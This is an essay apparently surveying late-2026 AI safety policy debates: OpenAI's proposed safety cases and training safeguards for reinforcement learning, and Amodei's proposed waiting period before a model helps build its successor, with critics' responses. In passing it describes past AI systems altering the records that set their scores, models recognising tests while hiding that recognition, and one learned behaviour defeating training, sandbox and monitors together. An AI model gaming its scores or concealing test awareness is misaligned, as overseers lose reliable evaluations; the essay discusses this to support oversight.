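On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

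OpenAI's first guidelines cover how companies train, contain and monitor models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and attack their own sandboxes to find gaps. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and set up alerts that automatically pause a run. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop when the rate passes a set threshold.

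Some of these measures address failures seen in earlier systems. Unalterable storage would make it much harder for a system to change the record that determines its score, as EURISKO's H59 and the Darwin Gödel Machine's marker-removing agent both did. The threshold for test recognition is less reliable, because if developers detect recognition mainly by reading a model's reasoning, the measured rate can fall when the model merely stops writing down that it recognizes a test.

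A safety case can use both proofs and tests as evidence, but it reaches a different kind of conclusion.

| | Proof | Test | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A stated property holds in every case the axioms cover | The system did well in the cases tried | The risk is acceptable in a stated setting |
| How people check it | A small program checks every step | They repeat the trials | Reviewers judge the argument and look for gaps |
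| Common weakness | The specification or the axioms leave something out | Real use differs from the trials | Several parts depend on the same wrong assumption |

Suppose a company's safety case relies on training to make harmful actions rare, a sandbox to block most of the rest, and monitors to catch most of what gets through. If each safeguard fails in one out of ten dangerous situations, independently of the others, all three fail together in one out of a thousand. But if the model has learned something that defeats all three in 1% of these situations, the combined failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times as high. A good safety case therefore has to give reasons for treating the failures as independent, and a machine can't check those reasons the way it checks a proof.

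OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. thezvi thought the guidelines might not be enough, but that a company that fully carried them out would be far ahead of present practice.

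### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

The heads of the companies had meanwhile begun to argue for slowing down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities had been growing too fast since the summer for safety work to keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he favoured checkpoints over an open-ended pause. A model that reached a certain capability level would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could go further.

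In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would keep a significantly more capable model from helping improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days as an experiment. Under the rule, using a model to build its successor would be a separate decision from using it for anything else. This makes sense because a fault in a model that builds models may pass to every later one, while the harm a fault does to one customer is limited.

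A wait of this kind delays development by less than its full length, because research continues with the old model. In an invented example, a company needs 180 days to develop its next model with the old model's help and 90 days with the new one's. During a 75-day wait, it does 42% of the work with the old model. The rest takes about 53 days with the new one, so the company finishes about 38 days later than it would have without the wait. If the new model cut the time only from 180 days to 150, the delay would be about 13 days. The rule therefore delays development most when AI is speeding up research the most.

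Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with a much more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). If the 60-to-90-day rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, an AI that matches the best human AI researchers would arrive about two months later, and an AI able to automate nearly all office work would arrive three and a half to five months later. Applying Anthropic's 14 days throughout would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that all of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

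He supports the idea but wants a longer wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total only twelve weeks.

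### How far to slow down

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many extra years of work. He also disagrees with Amodei about using safety cases to set the pace, and sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. People can apply such a limit without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

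OpenAI's experience gives another reason to limit the total. After it restricted Astra in August, the computing it allocated to training models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. A rule about one model may therefore mostly move research to other models.

Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. In June, Favaro and Clark had argued that a company stopping alone would change who is in front without giving society the wider discussion that a pause is supposed to allow. They favoured a coordinated slowdown, but only if each company could verify that the others had stopped, which they consider harder than counting missile silos.

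ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that China would simply overtake the United States. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Slower American progress would leave them less to follow. (In 2008, Hanson had listed leaks of information among the things that keep a leader from pulling far ahead.) The argument is a good one for a delay of a few months, but it does not cover the many years that Lifland wants, which is why he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

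Another objection is that a pause might never end. wolajacy argues that AI depends on the momentum of investment, that a pause would probably scare investors away, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it unlikely that people would forget about something so valuable for long. She thinks too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little. If she is right that development could restart, an unnecessary pause would be far less harmful than extinction, because the lost time could be made up later.

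Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they offer. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead the industry on safety also requires it to race towards more powerful AI. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's promises. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, but nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Amodei wants evaluators with the same access as employees at every frontier company, and they could check such dates. The 14-day rule would be harder to check because it exempts safety research, and much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable.
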